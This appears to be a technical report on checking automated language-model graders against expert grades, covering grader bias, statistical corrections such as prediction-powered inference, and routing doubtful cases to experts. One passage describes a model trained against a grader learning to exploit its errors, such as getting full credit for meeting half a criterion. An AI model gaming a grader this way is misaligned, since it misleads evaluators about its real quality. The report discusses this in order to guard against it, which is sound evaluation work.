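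Lin found no self-preference bias. Luna gave its own answers 0.874 on average and Sonnet 5's answers 0.886, while Sonnet 5 gave the two sets almost equal scores. Grading against an answer key probably leaves less room for favouritism than choosing freely between two pieces of work. To check for self-preference, an evaluator can subtract the expert grade from the automated grade and average the result for each model. If the grader overscores other companies' models by two points and models from its own company by eight, the bias is six points.

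Length is harder to separate from quality. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues retrained an open model, Apertus-70B, and its HealthBench score rose from 39.4% to 49.3%, but its answers also became longer. They applied OpenAI's length adjustment, which subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. The gain shrank from 9.9 points to 4.6. Another of their models led a competing model by 1.4 points before the adjustment and trailed it by 2.2 points afterward.

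This doesn't prove that the grader was biased, because longer answers may contain more of what physicians asked for. In Lin's study, longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with median rank correlations of 0.60 to 0.74. But Sonnet 5's answers were more than twice as long as Luna's and had the same average score. Lin concludes that the graders gave higher scores to answers that covered more of the criteria and gave no credit for length itself.

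The rubric can also reward padding even when the grader applies it correctly. Patel and colleagues point out that rubric grading doesn't usually check for false statements that no criterion mentions. If a model adds ten doubtful claims to an answer, one of them might meet another criterion, and the model would lose nothing for the other nine. Comparing automated and expert grades on long and short answers will expose this problem only if the experts judge the whole answer instead of applying the same rubric.

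A grader becomes even less reliable when a developer uses it to select the answers it will later score, or to train the model that writes them. Suppose a model writes four answers to a question, and the developer submits the one the grader scores highest. If the true quality of the answers and the grader's errors both have a standard deviation of ten points, the submitted answer will score about 14.6 points above average. Only half of that gain comes from better quality, and the other half comes from selecting an answer that the grader overrated.

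OpenAI used this kind of selection in GDPval, where GPT-5 chose the best of four attempts. Human experts judged the improvement from this and other changes, so errors by the GPT-5 judge couldn't inflate the result. Training against a grader is riskier than picking from four attempts, because the model can learn to exploit the grader's errors, such as giving full credit to an answer that meets only half of a criterion. Developers should therefore test with a different grader from the one used in training, and have experts read some of the highest-scoring answers.

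### When validation expires

Checking an automated grader against experts shows how well it grades the answers those experts graded, but newer models may make different mistakes. The RAND grader's result on the biology questions comes from answers by Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. Agnoli and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 against physician grades from a benchmark published in 2025, then applied it to search summaries from September 2026. In GDPval, agreement between the automated grader and experts was highest for the weakest models. More detailed answers from newer models can also expose gaps in a rubric, like the one in the UK AI Security Institute's petunia task.

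Better graders may offset some of this. But when Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma-4-31B screened medical training data for Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, they found only three of six factual errors and one of four fabrications. The sample is very small and the models had no expert rubric, but the results suggest that recent models can miss the kind of mistake that experts are meant to catch.

An evaluator should therefore collect some new expert grades whenever a much stronger model arrives, and repeat the whole check when the grading model itself changes. In the example, two experts would need 50 hours to grade 100 of a new model's answers, or 1% of the 5,000 hours needed to grade all its answers. If the gaps between automated and expert grades have a standard deviation of 20 points, those 100 answers would be enough to estimate the automated grader's average leniency towards the new model to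 within about four points.

### Can a validated grader replace experts?

Some evaluators think long expert answers can't be graded automatically, because a rubric can't foresee every error and the grader has to know the subject well enough to notice the ones it misses. If the model that wrote the answer lacks that knowledge, a similar model will probably lack it too. Among the studies here, Patwardhan and colleagues come closest to this view. They built and published an automated grader but still recommend human experts and don't consider the grader a full substitute.

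The case for automatic grading starts with disagreement among experts. If an automatic grader agrees with physicians as well as they agree with each other, replacing one physician with it should give results that are no worse, at a tiny fraction of the cost. Dev and colleagues describe autograders as a scalable solution across open-ended domains, which goes further than their evidence on experts allows. Their formal recommendation is narrower. They recommend using autograders in place of nonexpert graders or alongside them, and urge evaluators to check any grader against experts before relying on it.

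An automated grader can agree with each expert as often as another expert would and still produce a less accurate average score than a panel of experts. When many physicians share the grading, their differences in strictness partly cancel out, but a single automated grader makes the same kind of mistake across all 50,000 answers.

How much this matters depends on whether the grades are used to compare systems overall or to judge individual answers. Patel and colleagues had three models grade the answers that three leading systems gave to all 615 business questions. All three graders ranked the systems in the same order overall, but their rankings were identical on only 35% of individual questions.

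Sometimes even the averages depend on the grader. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compared a retrained version of the EuroLLM-9B model with the original on 516 patient cases. The retrained version won 34.2% of comparisons according to one grader, 50.5% with another and 70.7% with a third. The third grader uses the same chat format as the model that wrote the training answers, so a preference for familiar writing may partly explain its result. Running a second grader from an unrelated family costs little and would have revealed the conflict, but clinicians would still have to decide which grader was right.

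## Combining a few expert grades with many automatic ones

When automated graders disagree about which model is better, an evaluator can have experts grade a random sample of the answers rather than trust one automated grader. The evaluator then uses the average difference between the expert and automatic grades on that sample to correct the automatic average for the whole set. This removes the grader's bias, however poor the grader is. A good automated grader also reduces the number of expert grades needed, though usually by less than half.

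### Why more automatic grades don't help

Suppose experts would pass 60% of a model's answers. An automated grader passes 90% of the answers that experts would pass, but also 30% of those they would fail. It therefore passes 54% + 12% = 66% of all answers. With 10,000 graded answers, the 95% confidence interval is about 65% to 67%, which excludes the experts' 60%. Grading a million answers would narrow the interval but leave it centered near 66%.

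Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, write this bias as

bias = (1 − q) × (1 − b) − (1 − p) × b

Here b is the true pass rate, p is the share of good answers the grader passes, and q is the share of bad answers it fails. The bias depends on b, so it can differ between models even if the grader's error rates stay the same. With the rates above, a model with a true pass rate of 90% gets a measured rate of 84%, so a true gap of 30 points between the two models shrinks to 18.

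High agreement with experts doesn't rule out a large bias. If an automatic grader agrees with experts on 90% of answers, its errors on the rest could all be in the same direction, making a model's score up to ten points too high or too low. Two models' scores would have to differ by more than 20 points to guarantee that their ranking was correct.

An automatic grader can even reverse a ranking. Suppose it grades yes-or-no questions against its own answers, and every model under test is right wherever the grader is right. The models then differ only on questions the grader gets wrong, and there it marks correct answers as wrong, so the most accurate model gets the lowest score.

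In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) measured how misleading automatic averages can be on six sets of machine translations that people had already scored. They used scores from one language-model grader alone to compute 95% confidence intervals for the difference between two translation systems. Only about 30% of the intervals contained the true difference.

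### Correcting the average

The average expert grade for a whole set equals the average automatic grade plus the average difference between the two. The automated grader can supply the first part for every answer, and a random sample of expert grades can estimate the second:

estimate = average automatic grade over all answers + average of (expert grade − automatic grade) over the sample

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) gave the method its name and extended it to medians, regressions and other quantities. It calls the correction the *rectifier*. Survey statisticians already knew the formula for averages as the difference estimator. *AutoEval Done Right* (Boyeau and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to evaluating AI models.

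The table shows ten answers, each with an automatic grade from 0 to 10. An expert grades four of them, chosen at random.

| Answer | Automatic grade | Expert grade | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | | |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | 9 | | |
| 4 | 7 | | |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | −1 |
| 6 | 8 | | |
| 7 | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| 8 | 6 | | |
| 9 | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| 10 | 9 | | |

The ten automatic grades average 7.5, and the four differences average −1.25, so the estimate is 7.5 − 1.25 = 6.25. The expert grades alone average 5.75, which is lower because the sample happened to include weaker answers, with an average automatic grade of 7.0 instead of 7.5.

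Suppose the expert would have given the other six answers 7, 8, 5, 7, 5 and 7, making the true average 6.2. Over all 210 possible samples of four, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.19, compared with 0.54 for the expert grades alone. The differences between the expert and automatic grades vary much less than the expert grades do, so a small sample is enough to estimate their average.

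For a large set, the 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

1.96 × √(variance of the differences ÷ n + variance of the automatic grades ÷ N)

where n is the number of answers with expert grades and N the number with only automatic ones. With thousands of automatic grades, the second term almost disappears. What matters is how much the differences vary, not how large they are. A grader that is always ten points too generous does no harm, because the correction removes exactly ten points, while an erratic grader needs a larger expert sample.

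### Weighting the automatic grades

A very erratic grader can make the estimate worse than one from the expert grades alone. If automatic and expert grades are equally spread out, the formula above helps only when their correlation is higher than 0.5. A weighted version avoids this problem by relying less on a poor grader:

estimate = average expert grade in the sample + w × (average automatic grade over all answers − average automatic grade in the sample)

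A weight of 1 gives the original formula, and a weight of 0 ignores the automatic grades. The most precise estimate comes from

w = covariance of expert and automatic grades ÷ variance of the automatic grades

In the ten-answer example, estimating the weight from the four graded answers gives about 0.79, so the estimate is 5.75 + 0.79 × 0.5 = 6.14. The automatic grades don't need to use the experts' scale, because the weight converts between the two scales.

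With the best weight and a set much larger than the sample, the variance of the estimate is

variance of the expert grades × (1 − r²) ÷ n

where r is the correlation between expert and automatic grades. The automatic grades account for a share r² of the variation in the expert grades, which leaves only the rest for the sample to average out. So n expert grades are worth as much as n ÷ (1 − r²) expert grades without the grader's help. That makes each one worth 1.33 grades at a correlation of 0.5, 2.8 at 0.8 and 5.3 at 0.9. Put the other way round, as Chen, Guo and Li (2026) do in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, the number of expert grades needed falls by about r², or 25%, 64% and 81%.

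For pass/fail grades, Dorner and colleagues proved that no other unbiased method can do better with the same random sample if it uses only the grades and not the content of the questions.

### Savings in the example

The next table applies the formula to the 10,000 questions and five models, with a pass rate of 60% and one expert grade per sampled answer. It accounts for the sample being part of the set.

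| Correlation with experts | Expert grades per model for ±5 points | Hours for five models | Expert grades per model for ±2 points | Hours for five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automated grader | 369 | 461 | 2,305 | 2,881 |
| 0.5 | 280 | 350 | 1,835 | 2,294 |
| 0.8 | 136 | 170 | 973 | 1,216 |
| 0.9 | 72 | 90 | 539 | 674 |

A correlation of 0.8 is hard to reach with pass/fail grades. A grader that is equally accurate on good and bad answers has to agree with the experts about 90% of the time to reach it. At 80% agreement, the correlation is 0.59, and each expert grade is worth about 1.5 expert grades used without automatic ones. The physicians in HealthBench agreed with each other on only 77.5% of cases.

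Noise in the expert grades also limits the correlation. With the variances used earlier for quality (0.16) and grading noise (0.08), even an automated grader that measured each answer's true quality perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.82 with a single expert's grades. Each expert grade would then be worth at most three, and the last row of the table would be unattainable. Averaging two expert grades per answer raises the correlation, but it doesn't make the model's average score more precise for the same money.

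The evaluator has to measure the correlation between automatic and expert grades within one model's answers. If the answers come from both strong and weak models, an automatic grader can reach a high correlation just by telling the models apart, which doesn't help to estimate any one model's average.

The relevant correlation for comparing two models is between the difference in their expert grades on each question and the difference in their automated grades. This correlation can be low even when automated and expert grades correlate well for each model separately. For example, an automated grader may give lower grades on hard questions, as experts do, but fail to identify the better of two answers to the same question.

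Gao and colleagues tested this use of the method by repeatedly drawing 20 to 200 inputs with human scores and 800 with only automatic ones. The combined method detected real differences more often than human scores alone, and its intervals contained the true difference close to 95% of the time. It worked best when both systems translated the same inputs. Using separate inputs would have increased the variance by an average of 11% to 167%, depending on the dataset.

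### The limit on savings

Evaluators most want to test new models that may be better than any available grader. Dorner and colleagues proved that in this situation the automatic grades can at best double the value of each expert grade. The proof assumes that

- experts mark each answer as a pass or a fail, and the automated grader does the same
- experts grade a random sample of answers
- the automated grader agrees with the experts at least half the time, but no more often than the model under test gives a good answer.

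The last condition describes a grader that is no better at judging than the model is at answering. Suppose a model gives 90 good answers out of 100, and the grader makes ten mistakes. Even in the best case, where the grader catches all ten bad answers, it wrongly fails ten good ones, so half the answers it fails are good. The squared correlation is 0.44, so each expert grade is worth 1.8. This value approaches 2 but never exceeds it as the model and the grader both approach perfection. The limit is lower for weaker models. If the model is right 60% of the time and the grader agrees with experts 60% of the time, an expert grade is worth at most 1.2.

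An automatic grader that often agrees with the experts doesn't necessarily reduce the number of expert grades needed. A grader that passed 90% of this model's answers at random would often agree with the experts by chance and have no bias on average, but it wouldn't reduce that number because its grades would be uncorrelated with theirs.

The bound doesn't apply when judging is easier than answering. If the grader makes half as many mistakes as the model, the bound rises from 2 to 4, and with a quarter as many it rises to 8. A detailed rubric or a reference answer can make judging easier, since checking whether an answer mentions a drug interaction takes less knowledge than thinking of the interaction. The bound also doesn't cover expert scores on a scale, such as rubric points, or samples in which some answers are more likely to be chosen than others.

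Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible savings in expert labels on two existing tests. On MMLU, where each grader compared a model's answer with its own choice, an expert label combined with automatic grades was worth more than two expert labels alone only when the leading models of the time graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which has expert judgements of chatbot answers, it was worth less than two for all six models. Letting the grader report a probability instead of a yes or no helped somewhat. They add that in earlier studies, 100 human labels combined with automatic grades were rarely worth more than 150 human labels alone, and never as many as 200.

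These models are old by late 2026, but the proof doesn't depend on which models the evaluator uses. The bound still applies to better graders if the models they grade improve just as fast. The most promising way around it is to make grading easier than answering, as a good rubric does.

### Choosing answers with unequal chances

Evaluators learn little from expert grades on answers that the automated grader almost always grades correctly. They can send experts more of the answers that are hard to grade automatically, as long as every answer has a known chance of selection and the calculation corrects for the unequal chances.

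In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) do this by dividing each difference (expert grade minus automatic grade) by the answer's chance of being selected for expert grading. An answer with a 25% chance counts four times, because it stands for itself and three similar answers that no expert saw. They add up these weighted differences, divide by the number of answers in the whole set, and add the result to the automatic average.

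Suppose a set has 800 easy answers and 200 hard ones. Experts grade the easy answers one point lower than the automated grader does, and the hard ones 11 points lower, so the correct adjustment to the automated average is −3 points. Experts grade 5% of the easy answers and 30% of the hard ones, which is 40 easy and 60 hard answers. A simple average of their differences from the automated grades is −7 points. Weighting each answer by the inverse of its selection rate counts each easy answer 20 times and each hard one 3.33 times, which gives the correct −3.

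Expert grades are used most efficiently when each answer's chance of selection is proportional to the typical size of the automatic grader's error on similar answers, up to 100%. The evaluator has to estimate these errors in advance, for example from the grader's stated confidence. Poor estimates don't bias the result, but they can make it less precise. If an answer has a 1% chance of selection, the difference between its expert and automatic grades is multiplied by 100, so a single unexpected grade can move the average a lot.

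*Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026), which is about checking whether a model update has made anything worse, guards against this by setting a minimum chance of selection. It also requires the evaluator to set each chance before seeing the expert's grade. Under these rules, a biased or outdated automated grader can waste money but can't invalidate the conclusion. The method saves more labels by skipping cases where the old and new versions agree, though this saves little with long answers, which are rarely the same.

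### Dividing the budget

If automatic grades cost almost nothing, the evaluator should grade every answer automatically and spend the rest on experts. The division matters more when the automated grader is expensive, perhaps because it runs code or looks up every citation. For a set with no shortage of answers, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues derive the best share to send to experts:

share = √((cost of an automatic grade ÷ cost of an expert grade) × E ÷ (V − E))

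V is the variance of the expert grades, and E is the average squared difference between automatic and expert grades. With pass/fail grades, E is the share of answers where the two grades differ. When E is close to V or larger, the formula no longer applies and experts should grade everything.

In the example, an expert grade costs $25, and an automatic one might cost $0.40 with a strong model. At a pass rate of 60%, V is 0.24. If the grader disagrees with experts on 10% of answers, the best share is about 11%. A budget of $5,000 per model then pays for 1,627 automatic grades and 174 expert ones, with a standard error of 2.6 points. Spending the full $5,000 on experts would buy 200 grades, with a standard error of 3.5 points.

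With a cheaper grader at $0.004 per answer, grading all 10,000 answers costs $40, and the remaining $4,960 buys 198 expert grades. If this grader is equally accurate, the standard error falls to 2.3 points.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues tested their method on 1,073 comparisons between answers by GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. To estimate GPT-4's win rate with a typical error of five points, they needed about 40% of the budget that the expensive grader would have needed alone. But the expensive grader was also a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and they had trained the cheap one to predict its verdicts. An automated grader is unlikely to predict a human expert's verdicts as well.

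They also used a set of question-answering results with human labels. Combining the two kinds of label helped there too, but choosing answers for human labeling by difficulty was only slightly better than choosing them at random. The cheap grader's uncertainty varied too little from answer to answer to show where human labels would be most useful.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) reports a smaller saving from unequal sampling. When a smaller model was used to estimate where labels would help most, 144 labels gave the same precision on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU, as 200 chosen at random. In the example, a 28% saving would reduce the 369 grades per model to about 266, roughly the number needed with an automated grader that has a correlation of 0.5.

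Learning where the automatic grader goes wrong takes expert grades. When Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues had no similar data to learn from, they first had the expensive grader label 200 examples. An evaluator who needs only 136 to 369 expert grades per model can't spare many for this, so a plain random sample is the better choice for a first round. Its results can then guide which answers experts grade for later models.

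### When the correction fails

The method corrects the whole set only if the human-graded sample represents it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, require that whether an answer goes to a human not depend on the human's grade or the automatic one. Well-meaning evaluators can easily break this rule. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes researchers who have people label the texts on which a language model is least confident. Those labels may help improve the grader, but an unweighted correction based on them would be wrong, like the −7 points above. If an evaluator picks only the answers on which the grader is least confident, reweighting can't repair the sample either, because the other answers could never have been selected.

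With too few expert grades, the weighted version can be less precise than the expert grades alone, because it also uses them to estimate the weight, and that estimate may be poor. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for normally distributed grades, the weighted version helps only if the correlation is higher than 1 ÷ √(n − 2), where n is the number of expert grades. With 136 expert grades, the threshold is below 0.1, which is easy to meet. Dividing them among ten fields leaves about 14 per field and raises the threshold to 0.29.

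Estimating both the weight and the average from the same grades can also make the confidence interval too narrow. To avoid this, an evaluator can split the sample in half, estimate the weight on one half and the average on the other, swap the halves, and average the two results. Splitting the sample raises the threshold for 14 grades to 0.45. An evaluator with so few grades might do better to report one overall score, or to choose the weight in advance from an earlier model's results.

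Reusing one model's correction for the next is tempting because it would save all the expert work on new models. The *Rogan–Gladen* formula, which comes from medical testing, seems to allow this:

true pass rate = (automatic pass rate + q − 1) ÷ (p + q − 1)

For the grader at the start of this section, the formula gives (0.66 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (0.9 + 0.7 − 1) = 60%, which is correct. An evaluator could measure p and q once and reuse them for every later model, but only if the grader makes the same kinds of mistake on all of them.

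*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can fail. In the study, Mistral Large automatically graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, and the answer key took the place of expert grades.

| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | 4.8 points | – |
| Automatic grades alone | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
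| One Rogan–Gladen correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference, separate sample for each model | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made the error worse, and its interval still firmly favoured the wrong model. The grader was much worse at judging Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its value of p + q − 1, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect grader, was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. The formula divides by this number, so a low value magnifies any mismatch between the models.

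With separate samples, the estimate had the right direction but overstated the lead, and its interval narrowly missed the true value. The method is nearly unbiased over many samples, so an unlucky split of the questions may explain part of the error. Fiedler advises making weaker claims whenever p + q − 1 is low.

A shared correction can be wrong even when two models have similar values of p + q − 1. In mathematics, the two models were almost equal and these values didn't differ significantly, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. Each new model therefore needs its own expert sample. For a sixth model in the example, 136 to 280 grades would take 34 to 70 hours.

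The correction also can't remove the experts' own errors. It moves the automatic average towards the average grade these experts would have given the whole set. Where the experts make the same mistake as the automated grader, the two grades don't differ, so the error stays in the score.

One or two experts can grade a small sample, but spreading the same number of grades across more experts gives a more precise estimate. If experts vary in strictness as much as the HealthBench physicians did, the five-point margin from 136 grades widens to about 14 points with one expert and 5.8 with 20.

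## Sending hard cases to experts and speeding up their work

A corrected average shows what share of a model's answers experts would pass, but not which ones. When every answer needs its own verdict, an evaluator can accept the automatic grades in clear cases and send doubtful cases to experts. How much expert time this saves depends on how well the evaluator can tell, without an expert, which automatic grades are wrong.

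### Routing by uncertainty

Evaluators often judge how doubtful a grade is by repeating it:

1. The automated grader grades the same answer several times, with settings that let its output vary.
2. The evaluator takes the most common grade and measures how much the grades vary.
3. If they vary little, the most common grade stands.
4. If they vary a lot, an expert grades the answer, and the expert's grade replaces the automatic one.

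A simple measure of variation is

certainty = runs that gave the most common grade ÷ total runs

If a grader passes an answer in 19 of 20 runs, the certainty is 95%. If it passes the answer in only 13, the certainty is 65%, and with a threshold of 70% the answer goes to an expert. *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations* (2024), a study of physics grading, used entropy instead, which is 0 when all five runs agree and 1 when all five differ. If three of the five runs agree, the certainty is 60% whether or not the other two match each other, but the entropy is 0.42 if they match and 0.59 if they don't.

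Grading each of the example's 50,000 answers 20 times takes a million automatic grades, which would cost $4,000 at $0.004 per grade or $400,000 at $0.40.

Korthals, Akrong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Grading Through Self-Consistency and Selective Human Review*, tested SURE, a version of this procedure, on 46 students' answers to 130 coding exercises and open questions from a programming course. Three small OpenAI models each graded every answer 20 times against a rubric, on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. Three or four people also graded each answer, and their most common grade served as the reference.

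The researchers used 47 of the questions to choose a certainty threshold of 70% and the other 83 to test it. They simulated the human review by replacing the grade of each flagged answer with one of the human grades they already had, picked at random.

| Grader | Estimated chance of a correct grade |
|---|---|
| The human graders | 91% to 95% |
| All three models pooled, with human review | 93% |
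| gpt-oss-20b, with human review | 89% |
| gpt-5-nano, with human review | 87% |
| gpt-4.1-nano, with human review | 78% |

Pooling worked best because a single model often gave the same wrong grade in nearly every run, so nobody reviewed those grades. But the pooled grades also needed the most review. Reviewers still spent 42% to 74% of the time that full manual grading took, depending on the assignment. At those percentages, the example's 25,000 hours would fall to between 10,500 and 18,500.

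The review mattered most for individual students. Before it, the pooled grades put one student 3.2 points below the range of the human graders' marks on a ten-point scale. After the review, no student was more than 0.4 points outside the range. The 93% is somewhat inflated, though, because the grades that replaced the flagged ones came from the same people who had set the reference.

When Korthals and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5, review took about 7% of the manual grading time. With review, 40 of the 46 students received course grades within the human range, compared with 36 without it. Pooling GPT-5 with two weaker models raised the number to 44, but review then took about 60% of the manual time. GPT-5 gave very consistent grades whether or not they were right, and disagreement with the weaker models exposed some of its mistakes.

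Repeated grading worked less well in *SCOPE* (2026), which had language models choose the better of two answers five times. Taking the majority choice made the verdicts more accurate, but in five of six tests, the level of agreement was no better than chance at showing which verdicts were wrong. Five choices between two answers can only split 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so there are only three levels of agreement to distinguish cases.

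Vanhoyweghen, Holst and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop LLM Grading for Handwritten Mathematics Assessments*, had GPT-5.1 grade students' answers five times and measured the spread of the grades in several ways. They found no stable threshold that separated real errors from harmless variation, so a person checked every grade. An evaluator should therefore use expert-graded answers to test whether a model's certainty predicts its accuracy before relying on that certainty.

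The right threshold also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. Korthals and colleagues chose theirs with the F1 score, which treats an undetected error and an unnecessary review as equally bad. In the example, an unnecessary review costs $25. If a wrong verdict could lead a developer to release a model that gives dangerous advice, the threshold should be much higher.

### A threshold with a guarantee

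*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) presents a way to choose a threshold that guarantees a given level of agreement with people, and applies it to pairwise comparisons. People first judge a random set of comparisons, usually 500 in the experiments. The method then tests thresholds on this set, starting with the strictest.

Suppose the target is 90% agreement, so the automated grader may disagree with people on at most 10% of the comparisons it decides. At a threshold of 95% confidence, it decides 150 comparisons and disagrees with people on six, or 4%. Allowing for chance, the evaluator can be 90% confident that the true disagreement rate is below 6.9%, so this threshold passes. At a threshold of 80% confidence, the grader decides 250 comparisons and disagrees on 20, or 8%. The true rate could be as high as 10.7%, which is above the 10% limit, so this threshold fails. The evaluator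 stops there and uses the last threshold that passed.

In 1,000 trials on text summaries, the method met a 90% target 90.8% of the time, as designed, and decided 55.7% of the comparisons. Accepting every verdict where GPT-4's confidence was at least 90% met the target in only 42% of trials.

Jung and colleagues found that language models are overconfident when asked how sure they are. GPT-4's stated confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones with a score of 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They raised the score to 0.72 by prompting the model five times, each time with examples of a different person's choices, and averaging the results. To save money, they had a cheaper model judge each comparison first and used a stronger one only when the cheaper model's confidence was too low. Their system leaves the remaining cases undecided, and an expert evaluation would send those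 to the experts.

The guarantee holds only if the comparisons that people judged are a random sample of the same kind of cases the automated grader will decide, and if the confidence measure is informative enough that disagreement tends to rise as the threshold falls. It covers agreement with the majority of the human graders, who may be wrong.

The requirement for similar cases is harder to meet with new models. Jung and colleagues tested this by setting thresholds on some chatbots' answers and applying them to others', and still met their targets more than 90% of the time. But they divided the chatbots at random, so the second group wasn't systematically stronger than the first, whereas new models are usually stronger than old ones.

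The guarantee covers only the average, which is a bigger limitation for individual verdicts. An agreement rate of 90% across five models could mean 95% for four of them and 70% for the fifth. An evaluator who needs the guarantee for each model has to calibrate on each one separately, which takes 625 hours in the example with 500 expert grades per model.

The cases that reach the experts are also harder for people. On comparisons that the automated graders decided, an average of 90% of human graders sided with the majority, compared with 82% on comparisons that the automated graders left undecided. A single expert's verdict is therefore less reliable on these cases, so the evaluator may need to use some of the savings to get second and third opinions.

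### Auditing the accepted grades

Routing can't catch a mistake that the automated grader makes every time. If a rubric leaves out a valid method, for example, all 20 runs may fail an answer that uses it, and the certainty will be 100%. The only way to learn how often this happens is to have experts also grade some of the answers that weren't routed to them.

Suppose the evaluator accepts the automatic grades of 30,000 answers and sends the other 20,000 to experts. Experts also grade a random 300 of the accepted answers, which takes 75 hours and costs $7,500. If they find six wrong verdicts, the estimated error rate is 2%, or 600 of the 30,000. The exact formula that Jung and colleagues use for their thresholds gives an upper limit of 3.9% with 95% confidence, so as many as 1,170 verdicts could be wrong. If that is too many, the evaluator has to raise the threshold and audit again.

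The audit corrects only the six errors it finds. The evaluator should also look for their causes, because a problem such as a gap in the rubric probably affects other answers, which experts can then regrade. It also helps to include answers from each model and each field in the audit, since an overall error rate of 2% could hide a much higher rate in, say, tax law.

Experts shouldn't see the automatic grades or know which answers are part of the audit. If they only receive doubtful answers, they may start to look for faults, so the audited answers should go in the same queue as the flagged ones. Experts often disagree with one another, so counting every disagreement with a single expert as an error by the automated grader will overstate its error rate. A second expert should check the disputed verdicts.

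An evaluator can also ask the automated grader to report specific problems. One grading key by Vanhoyweghen and colleagues covers two ways to solve a calculus problem. If a student uses another sound method, the model may decide how to award the points but must flag the answer. These flags could catch some of the confident mistakes that repeated grading misses, provided the model recognises that the method is sound.

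Experts will have graded a much larger share of the doubtful answers than of the accepted ones, so a model's average score must use the weights described in the previous section.

### Screening before expert review

When most answers are wrong, automatic checks can discard many of them before experts read any. Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UQ*, collected 500 questions that had gone unanswered for at least two years on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They had several models answer the questions and used OpenAI's o3 model to check the answers in three stages:

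1. o3 guesses the question from the answer and compares the guess with the real question.
2. It looks for factual and logical errors.
3. It judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

o3 repeated each check, and a single failure was enough to reject an answer. Answers to 144 questions survived, so the checks removed every answer to the other 356. People, including subject experts and some of those who had asked the questions, reviewed 91 of the 144 and confirmed correct answers to ten. Many of the wrong answers cited references that don't exist, which the checks had missed.

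Nobody knows how many correct answers the checks rejected, but Nie and colleagues estimated this using about 500 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test with an answer key. The next table converts their percentages into numbers of answers.

| Check | Answers that passed | Correct answers that passed | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a simple prompt | 445 | 59 | 6 |
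| o3 with the three-stage check | 71 | 22 | 42 |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both with the three-stage check | 40 | 16 | 49 |

The three-stage check saved experts from reading about 85% of the answers, but it rejected nearly two thirds of the correct ones. With five repetitions instead of three, o3 rejected more correct answers, and a smaller share of the answers that passed were correct.

Screening becomes less useful as the models answering the questions improve. Only about 13% of these answers were correct, and the models that wrote them are well behind those of late 2026. If 60 out of 100 answers were correct and the three-stage check made errors at the same rates, it would reject about 39 correct answers and 35 wrong ones. A better checking model would presumably make fewer errors, but the evaluator would have to measure its error rates to confirm that.

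Screening therefore suits a search for rare successes, such as a solution to an open problem, where a few confirmed answers are valuable even if screening misses others. It isn't a fair way to judge each answer or a sound way to rank models. When Nie and colleagues ranked five models with six automatic checks, four models came first under at least one check.

### Grouping similar answers

Experts can also save time by giving one grade to many answers at once. *Powergrading*, by Basu, Jacobs and Vanderwende, describes software that measures how similar students' answers are and sorts them into groups and subgroups. A teacher can then grade a whole group with a single action and send everyone in it the same feedback.

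They tested it on ten short questions with 698 respondents, or 6,980 answers in all. According to slides by Basu (2016), only 2,532 of these answers were different, ranging from 57 for one question to 586 for another. Merging identical answers would therefore cut the work by 64%, even without any measure of similarity.

Grouping answers that are similar but not identical is riskier, because every answer in a group gets the same grade. *Semi-Supervised Clustering for Short Answer Scoring* reports a kappa of 0.504 for scores based on automatic groups. Using some of the teachers' work to guide the grouping, instead of only to grade the finished groups, raised kappa to 0.566, which is still modest agreement for answers that are quick to read.

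Answers of a page or two are almost never identical, so there are few duplicates to merge. Grouping similar answers can be dangerous, because software would put together two treatment plans that matched almost word for word, even if the only difference was a dose that made one of them unsafe.

### Showing experts the machine's marks

An automated system can also speed up grading by marking possible errors for the expert to check. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, tried this with 21 professional translators, who judged translations from English into German. A system based on GPT-4 highlighted possible errors and labelled each one minor or major. The translators could remove, change or add marks. They then gave each segment (about 18 words on average) a score from 0 to 100, with no suggested score from the system.

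| Measure | Unaided | With machine marks |
|---|---|---|
| Time per segment | 58 seconds | 52 seconds |
| Errors marked per segment | 0.45 | 1.63 |
| Average score | 81.8 | 76.7 |
| Correlation between two graders' scores | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| Correlation when the same person graded again | 0.22 | 0.49 |

Zouhar and colleagues emphasise that the time per marked error fell from 71 seconds to 31, but this is mostly because there were over three times as many marks. The total time fell by only 10%.

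Agreement between graders rose substantially. Some of this may be a real improvement, since translators are less likely to overlook errors that have been pointed out to them. But two graders given the same suggestions will also agree more if both follow them too readily, so higher agreement doesn't show that the scores are more accurate.

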